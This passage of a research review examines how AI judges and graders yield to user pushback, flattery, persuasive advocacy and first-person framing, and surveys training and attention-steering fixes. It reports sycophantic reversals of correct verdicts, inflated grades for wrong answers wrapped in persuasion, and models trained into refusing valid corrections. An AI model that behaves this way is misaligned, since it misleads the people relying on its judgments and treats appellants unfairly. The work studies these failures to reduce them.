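Repeating the same request is also a poor test of whether a judge will hold its verdict under pressure. Claude 4.6 Opus was the most consistent judge under trivial variation, changing 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. Disagreement among the nine judges before any pressure was the best warning sign that verdicts would change. The size of the initial majority had an average correlation of 0.59 (ignoring the sign) with how often verdicts on an item changed, compared with 0.42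 for consistency on repetition and 0.37 for consistency when the arguments swapped places. In one of the safety collections, claimed consensus also changed more two-way verdicts where human annotators had split (37%) than where they had been unanimous (27%). Some of the instability therefore comes from cases that are open to disagreement, and appeals probably contain many of these.

The researchers chose borderline items, which raises the rates. On an unfiltered sample from the same safety collection, scripted pressure changed 12% to 20% of two-way verdicts, 5 to 13 percentage points lower than on the borderline items. The adaptive persuader's success rate was 70% on both. The study had no human comparison, so we don't know how often human moderators would change their verdicts after ten turns of argument with a determined opponent.

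### Whether the changes were for the worse

Five of the six collections had accepted right answers, so the researchers could check whether each change moved away from the right answer. Under scripted pressure, 56% to 63% of changes did, and under the adaptive persuader 70% did. The researchers conclude that the judges' sycophantic tendencies "consistently overpower an accurate reassessment", but that doesn't follow from these figures alone.

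Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 two-way questions right and then changes ten verdicts at random. About eight of the ten will have been right, so 80% of the changes do harm even though the judge has no leaning towards wrong answers. Random changes produce a harmful share equal to the starting accuracy. More generally, if $a$ is the starting accuracy and $h$ the harmful share of changes,

$$\frac{h}{1-h} = \frac{a}{1-a} \times \frac{\text{corruption rate}}{\text{correction rate}}.$$

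With $h$ at 70%, a judge that started out 70% accurate gave up right and wrong verdicts equally readily. A judge that started at 90% gave up wrong verdicts almost four times as readily as right ones, which is respectable. One that started at 60% gave up right verdicts more readily than wrong ones, which would be worse than changing verdicts at random. *Jagged Judges* does not report the judges' starting accuracy, and the only such figure it contains, 60%, comes from an invented example with five items. The judges' real starting accuracy may well have been modest on borderline items, which would count against them.

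More than half of the changes to two-way verdicts were harmful, so the challenges made these judges less accurate overall, whatever their starting accuracy. But the researchers challenged every verdict, right or wrong. Real appellants are presumably more likely to challenge wrong ones, which would lower the starting accuracy $a$ among appealed decisions and make the same judge look better.

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini choose the better of two chatbot answers, then argued for the other one. The judges' initial verdicts matched human preferences 68% of the time. When challenged, the judges changed 45% of the verdicts that matched and 54% of those that didn't. Of all the changes, 64% were from a matching verdict to one that didn't match. Random changes would have made that figure 68%, so the judges were only slightly better than chance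 at choosing which verdicts to change.

In a second test, Dutta and Moharir chose the answer to argue for independently of the judge's verdict, so about half of the challenges supported what the judge had already said. The judges changed 19% of their verdicts, compared with 49% in the first test. The published figures imply that they did so about as often when the challenge agreed with them as when it disagreed. If so, the judges were reacting more to someone raising the matter again than to what that person said. This is hard to reconcile with the first test, where opposing challenges succeeded far more often, and the experiment used only 100 pairs of answers. A neutral request to reconsider changed no verdicts.

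A judge that changes its wrong answers much more often than its right ones can still lose accuracy if it started out accurate enough. In the 2023 experiment by Laban and colleagues, GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones, but its accuracy fell by 6 points because it had started at 88%. All ten models in that experiment changed wrong answers more often than right ones, yet all became less accurate.

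In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged answers that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had given to mathematical and medical questions. They argued for the right answer when the model had been wrong and for a wrong one when it had been right. The models moved from a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5% of cases and from right to wrong in 14.7%, so only a quarter of the changes were harmful, which seems to contradict the findings above. About 10% of changes were harmful in mathematics and 48% in medicine, possibly just because the models started with more wrong answers in mathematics and so had more to correct. The harmful shares in *SycEval* and the Meta study are therefore compatible, and neither shows by itself how well a judge responds to objections.

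A count of reversals also misses smaller concessions. *SPINE* (2026) scores each reply from 4, where the model holds its position and rejects the user's claim, down to 0, where it asserts the claim as its own. It separately records whether the model's correction still appears in the reply, because a model can avoid endorsing a false claim while leaving out the true one. Similarly, a reviewer on appeal could uphold a removal but stop naming the rule that the post had broken. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) has graders record the answers a model committed to at the start and at a later turn, but not judge whether the change was sycophantic. This separation is sensible because the same change of answer can be a good response to one appeal and a bad one to another.

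### Reasoning models

Only three of the nine judges in the Meta study, Grok 4.1 Reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were set to write out intermediate reasoning before answering. They were also the steadiest, keeping 79% to 81% of their verdicts on average over all tasks and kinds of pressure, while the other six kept between 42% and 70%. The fairest comparison is between the two versions of Grok 4.1, which kept 81% with reasoning and 65% without. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran with reasoning off, so they may be steadier with it on.

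*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) also found that reasoning models are steadier. The researchers gave nine of them 700 multiple-choice questions and followed every right answer with eight challenges in random order, including doubt, insults, an appeal to expertise and the suggestion of a specific wrong answer. Eight of the nine were significantly more consistent than GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, though the differences were small to moderate. GPT-4o is also older than most of them, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

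The differences among the reasoning models were larger. GPT-OSS abandoned its correct answer at least once on 5% of the questions, DeepSeek-R1 on 40% and Claude 4.5 on 52%, although the models often returned to the correct answer later. Claude 4.5 had the highest initial accuracy of the nine models, so a model that is usually right at first may still change its correct answers when challenged.

Li and colleagues challenged only correct answers, so a model that never changed its answer would have scored perfectly. Their results therefore do not show whether a model recognises bad objections or ignores all objections. Claude Opus 5, discussed in the previous section, came close to ignoring all objections.

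A model's confidence did little to identify the answers at risk of changing. Li and colleagues estimated confidence from the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its answer. These estimates averaged 93.5% and were barely related to whether the answer was right. Right answers in the least confident third changed 9.3% of the time, compared with 6.2% in the most confident third. Dutta and Moharir asked their judges to state their confidence, and all the figures were between 70 and 100 out of 100, even for verdicts that the judges then reversed. Agreement among different models, as in the Meta study, looks like a better guide.

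### Claimed expertise and the look of evidence

The studies found different effects from claims of authority. In Dutta and Moharir's first test, telling the judges that outside experts disagreed was the most effective challenge and changed 74% of verdicts. In Li and colleagues' study, a user's claim to be an expert was the least effective challenge, while suggesting a specific wrong answer was among the most effective for every model. In the Meta study, attributing a counterargument to an expert increased its effect on the first turn by at most about two points. In the 2023 experiment, models changed 57% of their answers when the user wrote "I don't think so, are you sure?" but only 47% when the user also claimed a PhD in linguistics. Models may discount credentials that users claim for themselves more than the opinions of third parties, but differences in the models' ages and the wording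 could also explain the pattern.

Material that looks like evidence can do more harm than plain contradiction. Fanous and colleagues used four increasingly elaborate objections. The first said only that the answer was wrong, and the others added a claim to authority, then a justification, and finally a citation with an abstract. A small language model wrote these additions. The plain contradiction produced the most corrections. The version with the citation produced the fewest corrections and the most changes from right to wrong, especially on medical questions, even though the model had no way to look up the reference.

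Argument can also undo the effect of earlier pressure. When Dutta and Moharir challenged verdicts several times in a row, 10% differed from the original after an expression of doubt and 39% after an appeal to authority. The figure fell to 19% after a further message that argued from the content of the answers. The outcome of an appeal could therefore depend on which message came last.

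## How far skilled argument sways a model judge

The objections in the previous section came from one person who wanted the model to change its mind. In a court case or an arbitration, two sides argue for opposite results, and the judge has to hear both, a principle lawyers call *audi alteram partem* ("hear the other side"). Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, point out that letting both sides speak does not satisfy this principle if no argument could move the judge. But a judge who always sides with the more skilful advocate decides who argued better rather than who was right, and who argued better may depend on who could afford the better lawyer.

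### Measuring persuadability

Suttle and Lillis tested where language models fall between these extremes. They used 15 appeal cases in which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. A dissenting opinion suggests that competent lawyers could decide the case either way, so good advocacy could affect the result. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, for a total of 1,200 arguments across the four models. Suttle and Lillis then randomly paired opposing arguments by different advocates and gave the pairs, with the facts, to 20 model judges. Most of the judge models took part twice, once with more reasoning and once with less. The judges gave about 24,000 verdicts in all.

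Each advocate was equally likely to argue for either side, so a judge that ignored the arguments would let each advocate win about half the time. The measure of persuadability is the distance from that half:

$$p_2 = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two advocates' win counts, and $n$ is the number of cases they argued against each other. If one advocate wins 75 cases out of 100, the score is (75 − 25)/200 = 0.25. The score reaches its maximum of 0.5 when one advocate wins every case.

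Suppose a judge decides some cases purely on the merits and gives all the others to the stronger advocate. Because the sides were allocated at random, the stronger advocate also wins half of the cases decided on the merits. The share of cases decided by advocacy is then twice the score, so a score of 0.25 means that advocacy decided half of the cases.

Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges scored between 0.08 and 0.20, so the stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of the time. For each judge, the pairing with the widest gap was usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o. Scores in these widest pairings ranged from 0.13 to 0.41, which means win rates of 63% to 91%. If the simple picture above is right, the choice of advocate decided between a quarter and four fifths of the cases in those pairings. The low end of the averages is partly noise, because the formula counts any lead as persuasion, even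 one due to chance. In an experiment of this size, a judge that tossed a coin would score about 0.04.

### Two reasons for a low score

A judge that decided at random would score close to zero because it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one. So would a judge with firm, well-founded views, because it does not need the advocates' help. Suttle and Lillis ran further tests to tell these two cases apart.

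Suttle and Lillis first reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in the cases that GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 had argued. This should make no difference, but it changed the winner in 11% to 58% of cases, depending on the judge. Of the 20 judges, three significantly favoured the party presented first and five the party presented second. Suttle and Lillis conclude that order has more effect than ordinary variation between runs would explain. That is clear for most judges but doubtful for the most consistent ones. With no arguments to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two identical runs would disagree in roughly 8% to 15% of cases. Reversing the order changed the winner in 11%, which is within that range.

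They then removed one of the advocates. Each judge first decided the case from the facts alone, then received one of GPT-5.1's arguments for the opposite result. In one version the argument came in a fresh prompt that did not mention the first decision, and in the other it came as the user's reply to that decision. The table shows six of the 20 judges.

| Judge | Average score, two advocates | Winner changed when order reversed | Verdict changed, fresh prompt | Verdict changed, reply |
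|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning* | 0.11 | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, more reasoning | 0.11 | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 0.10 | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 0.19 | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| Magistral Small | 0.11 | 38% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 58% | 82% | 77% |

*Gemini 3.1 Pro in the last three columns.

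Magistral Small changed its verdict almost every time it read an argument for the other side, although the first column alone makes it look as independent as GPT-5.1. It probably scored low with two advocates because both arguments convinced it and something irrelevant broke the tie. GPT-5 nano looks similar. An operator who chose a judge for its low persuadability could therefore pick the worst one in the table.

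Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted a single argument in a fresh prompt but gave way in more than half of cases when the argument came as a reply. The other Claude configurations showed the same pattern, while GPT-5.1 was somewhat firmer when it could see its own earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's behaviour to sycophancy, which two opposing advocates largely neutralise because there is no single user to agree with. A model that does well in tests with two advocates, as in a commercial dispute, may therefore do badly in a typical moderation appeal, where only the appellant writes in.

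### Legal content and presentation

A strong advocate can win by raising a point the judge would otherwise have missed, or by presenting the same points better. Only the first gives the judge a reason to change its mind. To separate the two, Suttle and Lillis had the advocates write half their arguments from the facts alone and the other half with a summary of the arguments the real lawyers had made. If the weaker advocates were losing because they missed good points, the summary should have narrowed the gap between them and the stronger ones. The gap narrowed for 14 of the 20 judges, but the differences were small and none was statistically significant.

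A more direct test matched each advocate with the summary against the same advocate without it. The version with the summary won more often in all eight pairings of two advocates and four judges, with win rates from 51% to 68%. Eight out of eight would be unlikely by chance if the results were independent, but the judges were choosing between arguments from the same two advocates, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. GPT-4o gained more from the summary than GPT-5.1 did, which would be expected if it had been missing more points.

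The third test compared US and Irish cases, and the average score was higher for the US cases in 34 of 40 comparisons. Models probably contain more information about US law than Irish law, and Suttle and Lillis take the result as a sign that the judges were responding to legal substance, which they could assess better in the US cases. But there were only five cases per country, and the Irish ones may have left less room for argument. One could also expect good knowledge of the law to make a judge harder to persuade.

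Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments for the same side and picked the argument in each pair that was more likely to persuade a judge. Both preferred GPT-5.1's arguments overall, as the model judges did. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 pairs, barely more than chance, so their disagreement with the models is weak evidence about who was wrong. Nobody gave the same cases to experienced human judges, so we also don't know whether a score of 0.10 is high or low by human standards.

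### Persuasive wording around a wrong answer

Split appeal cases have no agreed right answer, so a changed verdict may or may not be a mistake. Mathematics avoids this problem. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected wrong solutions to problems from six test sets and asked 14 models to mark them from 0 to 5. They then added persuasive remarks to the solutions without changing the mathematics. The remarks were of seven kinds, including flattery, pleas for sympathy, claims of expert approval and appeals to the marker's own past decisions.

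The remarks raised scores by up to 8%. The paper gives detailed results for four of the models on six test sets, making 24 combinations for each kind of remark. Remarks about the effort behind the solution raised the score in 23 of them and appeals to past decisions in 22, but pleas for sympathy did so in only 7. Appeals to past decisions had the largest effect, averaging 3.6% in the cases where they raised the score. In Qwen 2.5 72B, pleas for sympathy lowered the score on all six test sets. Combining techniques increased the effect, larger models were not much harder to sway, and instructions meant to counter the persuasion helped only partly.

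These effects are small in absolute terms. The 8% rise took GPT-3.5 Turbo's average mark on one set from 3.88 to 4.19. Without any persuasion, Qwen 2.5 72B already gave the wrong solutions about 3.5 marks out of 5 on most sets. Some of that may be fair partial credit, but failing to notice errors looks like a bigger weakness in these markers than susceptibility to flattery. A tenth of a mark can still matter to a candidate just below a grade boundary, and only candidates who know to use persuasion gain it.

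All 14 models are now old, and the most recent OpenAI model among them is GPT-4.1 mini. The closest evidence on recent models comes from simulated criminal trials, which use emotional rhetoric.

### Sympathy and precedent

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, while the human judges had done the opposite.

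*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), which reports the original experiment, found that precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more. The rate at which the judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. Yet the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's character. A judge's stated reasons are therefore poor evidence of what influenced the decision, and this probably applies to models as well.

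Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected their decisions, so we can't conclude that human judges generally follow their sympathies. They also found at best weak evidence that the law made a difference. The finding that precedent has little influence has held up better. Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, found no precedent effects among 299 judges from seven countries.

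In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Posner and Saran report that they tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the human judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and even told it to take sympathy into account. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Later experiments had similar results. In an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that models had applied the rules on which state's or country's law governs a dispute consistently and without mistakes, while human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made errors.

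Posner regards this strictness as a possible weakness. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) compared the 31 judges with 91 students from elite US law schools and found the students strict in the same way, following the law rather than their sympathies. If experienced judges are better at the job than students, knowing when to depart from a rule may be part of the skill. But experience may also have taught the judges bad habits, and the experiment cannot show which explanation is right. The case for strictness is stronger for exam marks and removed posts, because the people affected can read the rules in advance and a sympathetic exception for one of them is unfair to the rest.

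Newer models vary in how strictly they apply rules. *JusticeAxis* (2026) classifies each of a model's judgments as closest to the correct judgment, to a rigid application of the rules, or to discretion without a legal basis. GPT-5.6 was closest to the correct judgment in 94% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 84%, and both erred mostly by being too rigid. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open-weight model, was closest to the correct judgment in only 34% of cases and to discretion without a legal basis in 45%.

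Emotional appeals by the defendant sometimes backfire with recent models. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors with varied backgrounds and politics in 500 invented criminal cases. Each juror decided each case with and without a statement of about 15 sentences in which the defendant sought sympathy, justified the act or expressed remorse. Depending on the model, 68% to 86% of verdicts stayed equally severe. When severity did change, 14 of the 20 models became harsher more often than milder. Claude Opus 4.6 became harsher in 13.7% of cases and milder in 7.9%. Gemini 3 Flash was the main exception, becoming harsher in 5.3% and milder in 15.0%. GPT-5.5 shifted in each direction in about 9% of cases, which could be ordinary variation between runs.

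Wu suggests that jurors may take an emotional plea as a sign of guilt. A simpler explanation for some of the harsher verdicts could be the facts in the statements. In one case, a woman whose partner died of a stab wound says that he came at her with a bottle and that she was thinking only of making him stop. This supports self-defence, but it nearly admits that she stabbed him. A juror who reacts to that admission is responding to evidence. The experiment therefore shows that heartfelt statements do not reliably win over these models, but it does not show that the models ignored the emotion and weighed only the facts.

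### Who tells the story

GPT-4o ignored sympathy when it was part of the case file, but Dutta and Moharir's judges, which included GPT-4o, often gave way when a user argued with them. One difference is that the defendant in the file was a third person, not the user. In *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, Farzi, Dietz and Carton tested how much making the user a party to the dispute affects a model's judgment when the user doesn't argue. They took discussions between Wikipedia editors that had ended in a personal attack and replaced one editor's username with "Me", without changing what the editors had written. Four small or older models then judged whether an attack had taken place, who had made it and whose behaviour was more problematic.

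With real usernames, the models blamed the attacker 66.7% of the time. This fell to 58.5% when the attacker was labeled "Me" and rose to 70.5% when somebody else was labeled "Me". When the researchers removed the attack itself, leaving only the earlier exchanges, the gap between the two "Me" versions grew from 12 points to 16.5. The models' answers on whether there had been an attack hardly changed with the narrator. The narrator's identity mattered more for questions that called for an overall judgment of people.

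Calling the attacker "Me" reversed 27% of the verdicts that had originally blamed the attacker, and 41% when the attack was hidden. These figures overstate the bias because they leave out verdicts that changed the other way. The net fall was 8 to 10 points. The improvement when an innocent editor was "Me" only partly reflects better judgment, because models seldom name the narrator and so have one fewer wrong answer to choose. The gain in identifying the attacker was about 16 points in some two-person conversations and close to zero in those with six or more people.

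People usually write appeals in the first person, which may bias a reviewer towards the appellant regardless of the arguments. Rewriting appeals in neutral form, as described in a later section, would remove this cue.

### Which parts of rhetoric track the truth

Skilled advocates probably improve decisions most when they find a relevant point that the judge had overlooked. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) offers an example from criminal law. Models that predict judgments lean towards guilt, and adding arguments from AI lawyers reduced that lean. The study used judgments of innocence from the public records of the Supreme Court of Korea. Less bias towards guilt does not guarantee more accuracy, since a model can also acquit too many people, but in this setting a model judge given no defence arguments was already biased towards guilt.

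The number of arguments is a much weaker guide. Three independent, valid points are better than one, but padding also makes a list longer. Suttle and Lillis found that all four Qwen configurations favoured the advocate who made more points, who won 55% to 59% of the time. With Gemini 3 Pro as judge, that advocate won only 43% to 45% of the time. The two model families read the same arguments but leaned in opposite directions, so at least one was probably responding to something other than merit.

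In the same experiment, submissions that relied mainly on the wording of the law did better than those that relied mainly on its purpose. Suttle and Lillis caution that advocates may turn to a law's purpose when its wording is against them. If so, the choice of argument is a sign of how strong the position is, much as the missing invoice was in the counterfeit trainers example. But it should count for little once the judge has read the law, and it would stop being a useful sign if advocates learned to open with the wording in every case.

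The order of the arguments, the word "Me" and praise for the marker have no such connection with the merits. Both sides can use them equally, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and any effect they have on a verdict is an error. The same is true of sympathy, unless the rules make hardship relevant. Fluent presentation is harder to classify, because it can help a judge understand a sound point but also helps unsound ones pass. The experiments on legal arguments could not measure how much each of these effects contributed to the advocates' success.

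## Training and steering models to respond to evidence and not pressure

A developer can make a model less sycophantic by fine-tuning it (training it further) on conversations in which a user makes a mistaken objection and the model keeps its answer. The model may then start to reject good objections too, which researchers call overcorrection.

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured overcorrection in small versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. In 1,000 cases where a model had answered a question wrongly, the user hesitantly suggested the right answer. Models fine-tuned on a standard set of anti-sycophancy examples accepted only 27% to 47% of these corrections. Models that were instructed to think step by step, without the fine-tuning, accepted 61% to 75%.

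A high acceptance rate is not good in itself, because the user gave no reason and a model that accepted every suggestion would have scored 100%. In a companion test, the question contained a false claim by the user. The models told to think step by step answered 4% to 9% of these questions correctly, and the fine-tuned models 20% to 24%. Unmodified models answered 48% to 57% correctly when there was no false claim. Fine-tuning therefore made the models modestly more resistant to false claims, but it also seems to have stopped them from accepting a large share of the valid corrections.

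Beigi and colleagues' own method, SMART, trains the model to reason towards the answer instead of training it to disagree. The model first writes many alternative lines of reasoning for each question, branching more where it is less certain what to write next. Each step earns a reward equal to the uncertainty it removes,

$$r_t = H_{t-1} - H_t$$

where the entropy $H_t$ measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers after step $t$. If a step moves the model from an even split over four answers to 70% on one and 10% on each of the others, the entropy falls from 2 bits to about 1.36, and the step earns 0.64 (before some rescaling). A correct final answer earns a further reward of 1. Reinforcement learning then makes the better-rewarded reasoning more likely. Taken literally, the formula also rewards a step that makes the model sure of a wrong answer, so the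 final reward has to do the work of keeping the reasoning honest.

The SMART models accepted 65% to 80% of the valid corrections. On questions with a false claim, accuracy rose to 43% for Mistral and 50% for Qwen2.5. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer did worse on both tests. But the gains depended partly on wording. Llama 2 answered 52% of questions correctly after the challenge used in training, but 39% after a paraphrase of it. All three models date from 2023 or 2024 and have since been replaced by much stronger ones.

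### Training on both kinds of case

One-sided training data can explain overcorrection. If every training example with an objection shows the model keeping its answer, the model can get a perfect score by never changing its answer, without reading the objections. It then resembles a reviewer who raises the threshold for reversal but gets no better at rating appeals. If half of the objections are right, a model that never changes its answer scores only 50%, as does one that always changes it. To do better, the model has to find something that distinguishes good objections from bad ones.

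In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) built training data of this kind by having two small models debate trivia questions. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative replies, some argumentative, some yielding and some resistant, so each debate branched into a tree. A reply scored one point if its answer was right, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it. A bare "I disagree" could therefore score well if it later led the debate to the right answer. They paired alternative replies that had different answers, discarded some examples of resistance, which were more common, to balance the set, and trained models to prefer the higher-scoring reply in each pair.

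They also trained models on only one kind of example. The table shows how Llama 3.1 70B then did on new trivia debates. Half of the debates had an incorrect objection to a correct answer, and the other half had a correct objection to an incorrect answer.

| Training examples | Kept the right answer | Accepted the right correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
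| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training only on resistance didn't even make this model better at resisting, perhaps because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. The trade-off was clearer in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Resistance training raised the share of right answers it kept from 27% to 55%, but cut the share of corrections it accepted from 59% to 19%. When trained on examples of both resisting and accepting correction, it kept 62% of its right answers and accepted 60% of corrections.

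Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then found that they could predict whether the smaller model would switch answers 96% of the time from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. That is a good defence against bluster, but it means the model relied mostly on what it had already learned. A model may well have learned who scored in the 1966 World Cup final, but appeals often depend on facts it cannot have learned, such as whether a particular shop bought its trainers from the manufacturer.

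Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, came closer to an appeal by giving models supporting material, such as an encyclopedia passage, instead of a bare suggestion. They trained four small open-weight models on four collections of questions. Training models only to resist pressure made them give way less often in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and collection, but in 9 of those 12 it also made them worse at using evidence. On a fact-checking collection, Llama 3.1 8B gave way to pressure 33 points less often but also corrected itself on good evidence 54 points less often. The other 4 combinations all involved Qwen3-8B, which gave way more often after the training.

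Training on both kinds of case helped, but in 7 of the 16 combinations the two abilities still did not improve together. Balanced data are therefore necessary, or close to it, but not sufficient. Ma and colleagues also found that all four models used the same evidence less when the user presented it as a personal opinion than when it came as a reference note, with an average drop of between 7 and 15 points. A model can therefore be both sycophantic and reluctant to use evidence from users.

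### Why the two abilities are hard to separate

This may be because resisting pressure and using evidence depend on the same parts of the model. Ma and colleagues ranked the neurons that contributed most to each behaviour on one collection of questions. Depending on the model, 32 to 45 of the top 50 neurons for yielding to pressure were also in the top 50 for updating on evidence.

In their work on in-context updating, Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 of the several billion weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in Llama 3.1 8B to zero. They chose these weights using only examples in which the model had yielded to a user. The model then gave way to a user's pushback 49% of the time instead of 85%, and its general abilities were nearly unchanged. But when a reliable source offered the right answer to a question the model had got wrong, its log odds moved less than half as far towards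 that answer as before. Setting the same number of similar weights to zero at random had almost no effect.

*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) gives a reason to think the overlap is not fixed. Lee trained a simple classifier on a model's internal state to tell which wrong answers the model would correct after a challenge, then used it to predict which right answers the model would abandon. If a single tendency to change answers were behind both, the classifier should work for both. It added useful information when the model had to reply briefly, but not when the model had room to finish its reasoning. Lee tested small models, and nobody has shown whether the same holds for the strongest ones.

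### Turning attention down and up

*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes SPAE, a method that intervenes while a model processes a particular message, rather than changing the model permanently through training. SPAE relies on attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token (a word or word fragment) influences what a language model writes next. A standard attention layer gives every earlier token a share of the attention, and the shares add up to 100%.

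SPAE calls the same model twice. In the first call, the model quotes the passages that it considers pressure and the passages that it considers relevant information. Software matches these quotes to tokens in the original message. In the second call, the model answers the original message while the software adjusts its attention. If the pressure tokens have a combined share $s$, multiplying their weight by $\alpha$ and rescaling everything to 100% gives them a new share of

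$$s' = \frac{\alpha s}{1-(1-\alpha)s}.$$

The software then raises the share of the information tokens by a fixed amount, up to a cap. For Qwen3.5-9B, He and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.3, the increase to 50 percentage points and the cap to 70%. Suppose the pressure tokens start with 20% of the attention and the information tokens with 10%. The first adjustment reduces the pressure share to 7% and raises the information share to about 12%. The second raises the information share to 62%, which reduces the pressure share to 3%. Some models also have layers that keep a running summary instead of attention shares. In those layers, SPAE changes how strongly each token enters the summary.

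He and colleagues tested five models on 300 questions, each in six versions. The versions added a right or wrong claim by the user, a passage that agreed or disagreed with the usual answer, or a wrong claim together with a disagreeing passage. With SPAE, Qwen3.5-9B followed the user's wrong claim 6.0% of the time, down from 24.5%, and followed the disagreeing passage 60.2% of the time, up from 50.5%. When a message contained both the wrong claim and the disagreeing passage, it followed the passage in 58% of cases, up from 44%. SPAE had the best balance between resisting claims and following passages on all five models, although the models still often kept their original answer when the passage contradicted it.

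Most of the benefit depends on marking the right tokens. When the software adjusted the same number of tokens chosen at random, the gap between the rates of following passages and following claims fell from 54 points to 12, worse than the unmodified model's 26. With perfect marking, taken from the researchers' own labels, the gap was 60 points. The five models marked pressure more reliably than information, and they missed more when a message contained both. Removing the pressure from attention completely reduced accuracy from 97% to 93% when the user had been right.

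Marking is likely to be harder in an appeal. In He and colleagues' tests, pressure was always an unsupported claim and information was always a passage or note. An appeal that only pointed to the words "Breast Cancer" on the removed photographs would have contained no document, so a model might have marked it as pressure. The disagreeing passages were also deliberately false, with the real answer replaced by another, and the model was counted as successful when it accepted them. SPAE therefore makes a model rely more on documents, including forged ones. Someone else would have to check whether the shop's invoice was genuine.

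### How much room the model has to reply

In the main experiment, Lee gave multiple-choice questions to four small open-weight models without modifying them, then challenged each model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Each model wrote a free-form reply, up to a set number of tokens, before giving a final answer.

| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy (points) |
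|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, academic | 96 | 12.3% | 8.4% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, academic | 1,024 | 43.2% | 13.6% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, academic | 96 | 21.8% | 13.0% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, academic | 1,024 | 43.1% | 12.6% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 96 | 21.3% | 3.6% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 1,024 | 49.6% | 3.6% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, academic | 256 | 27.3% | 16.9% | +1.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, academic | 1,024 | 33.7% | 19.7% | +2.2 |

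With short replies, the Qwen models lost a little accuracy or stayed about level (only the loss for Qwen3-8B was statistically significant). With long replies, all the Qwen results were statistically significant gains. The longer limit greatly raised the correction rate but did not lower the corruption rate. OLMo-2 still lost 1.2 points on the school science questions with long replies, though this could be chance. Its starting accuracy there was 76.6%, above its break-even point of 74.2%.

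In this comparison, the models gave their first answers without any written reasoning, so much of the gain after the challenge may come from working the question out for the first time. Lee did not give the models the same chance to reason in writing without challenging them. If the reasoning is what helps, an operator should allow it for the initial decision too, without waiting for a complaint.

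A model's tone can also differ from its decision. OLMo-2 opened 80% of its long replies with a concession such as an apology, but usually kept its correct answers. An appellant who received such a reply could easily think the appeal had succeeded.

### Overconfidence and oversensitivity in one model

Lee's models could see their first answer when they gave their second. Kumaran and colleagues measured the effect of this on Gemma 3 12B. The model changed its choice in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When another model advised the opposite, it changed its choice in 39% of cases with the answer visible and 85% with it hidden. It never changed a visible answer when it received no advice. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, were also less likely to change answers they could see.

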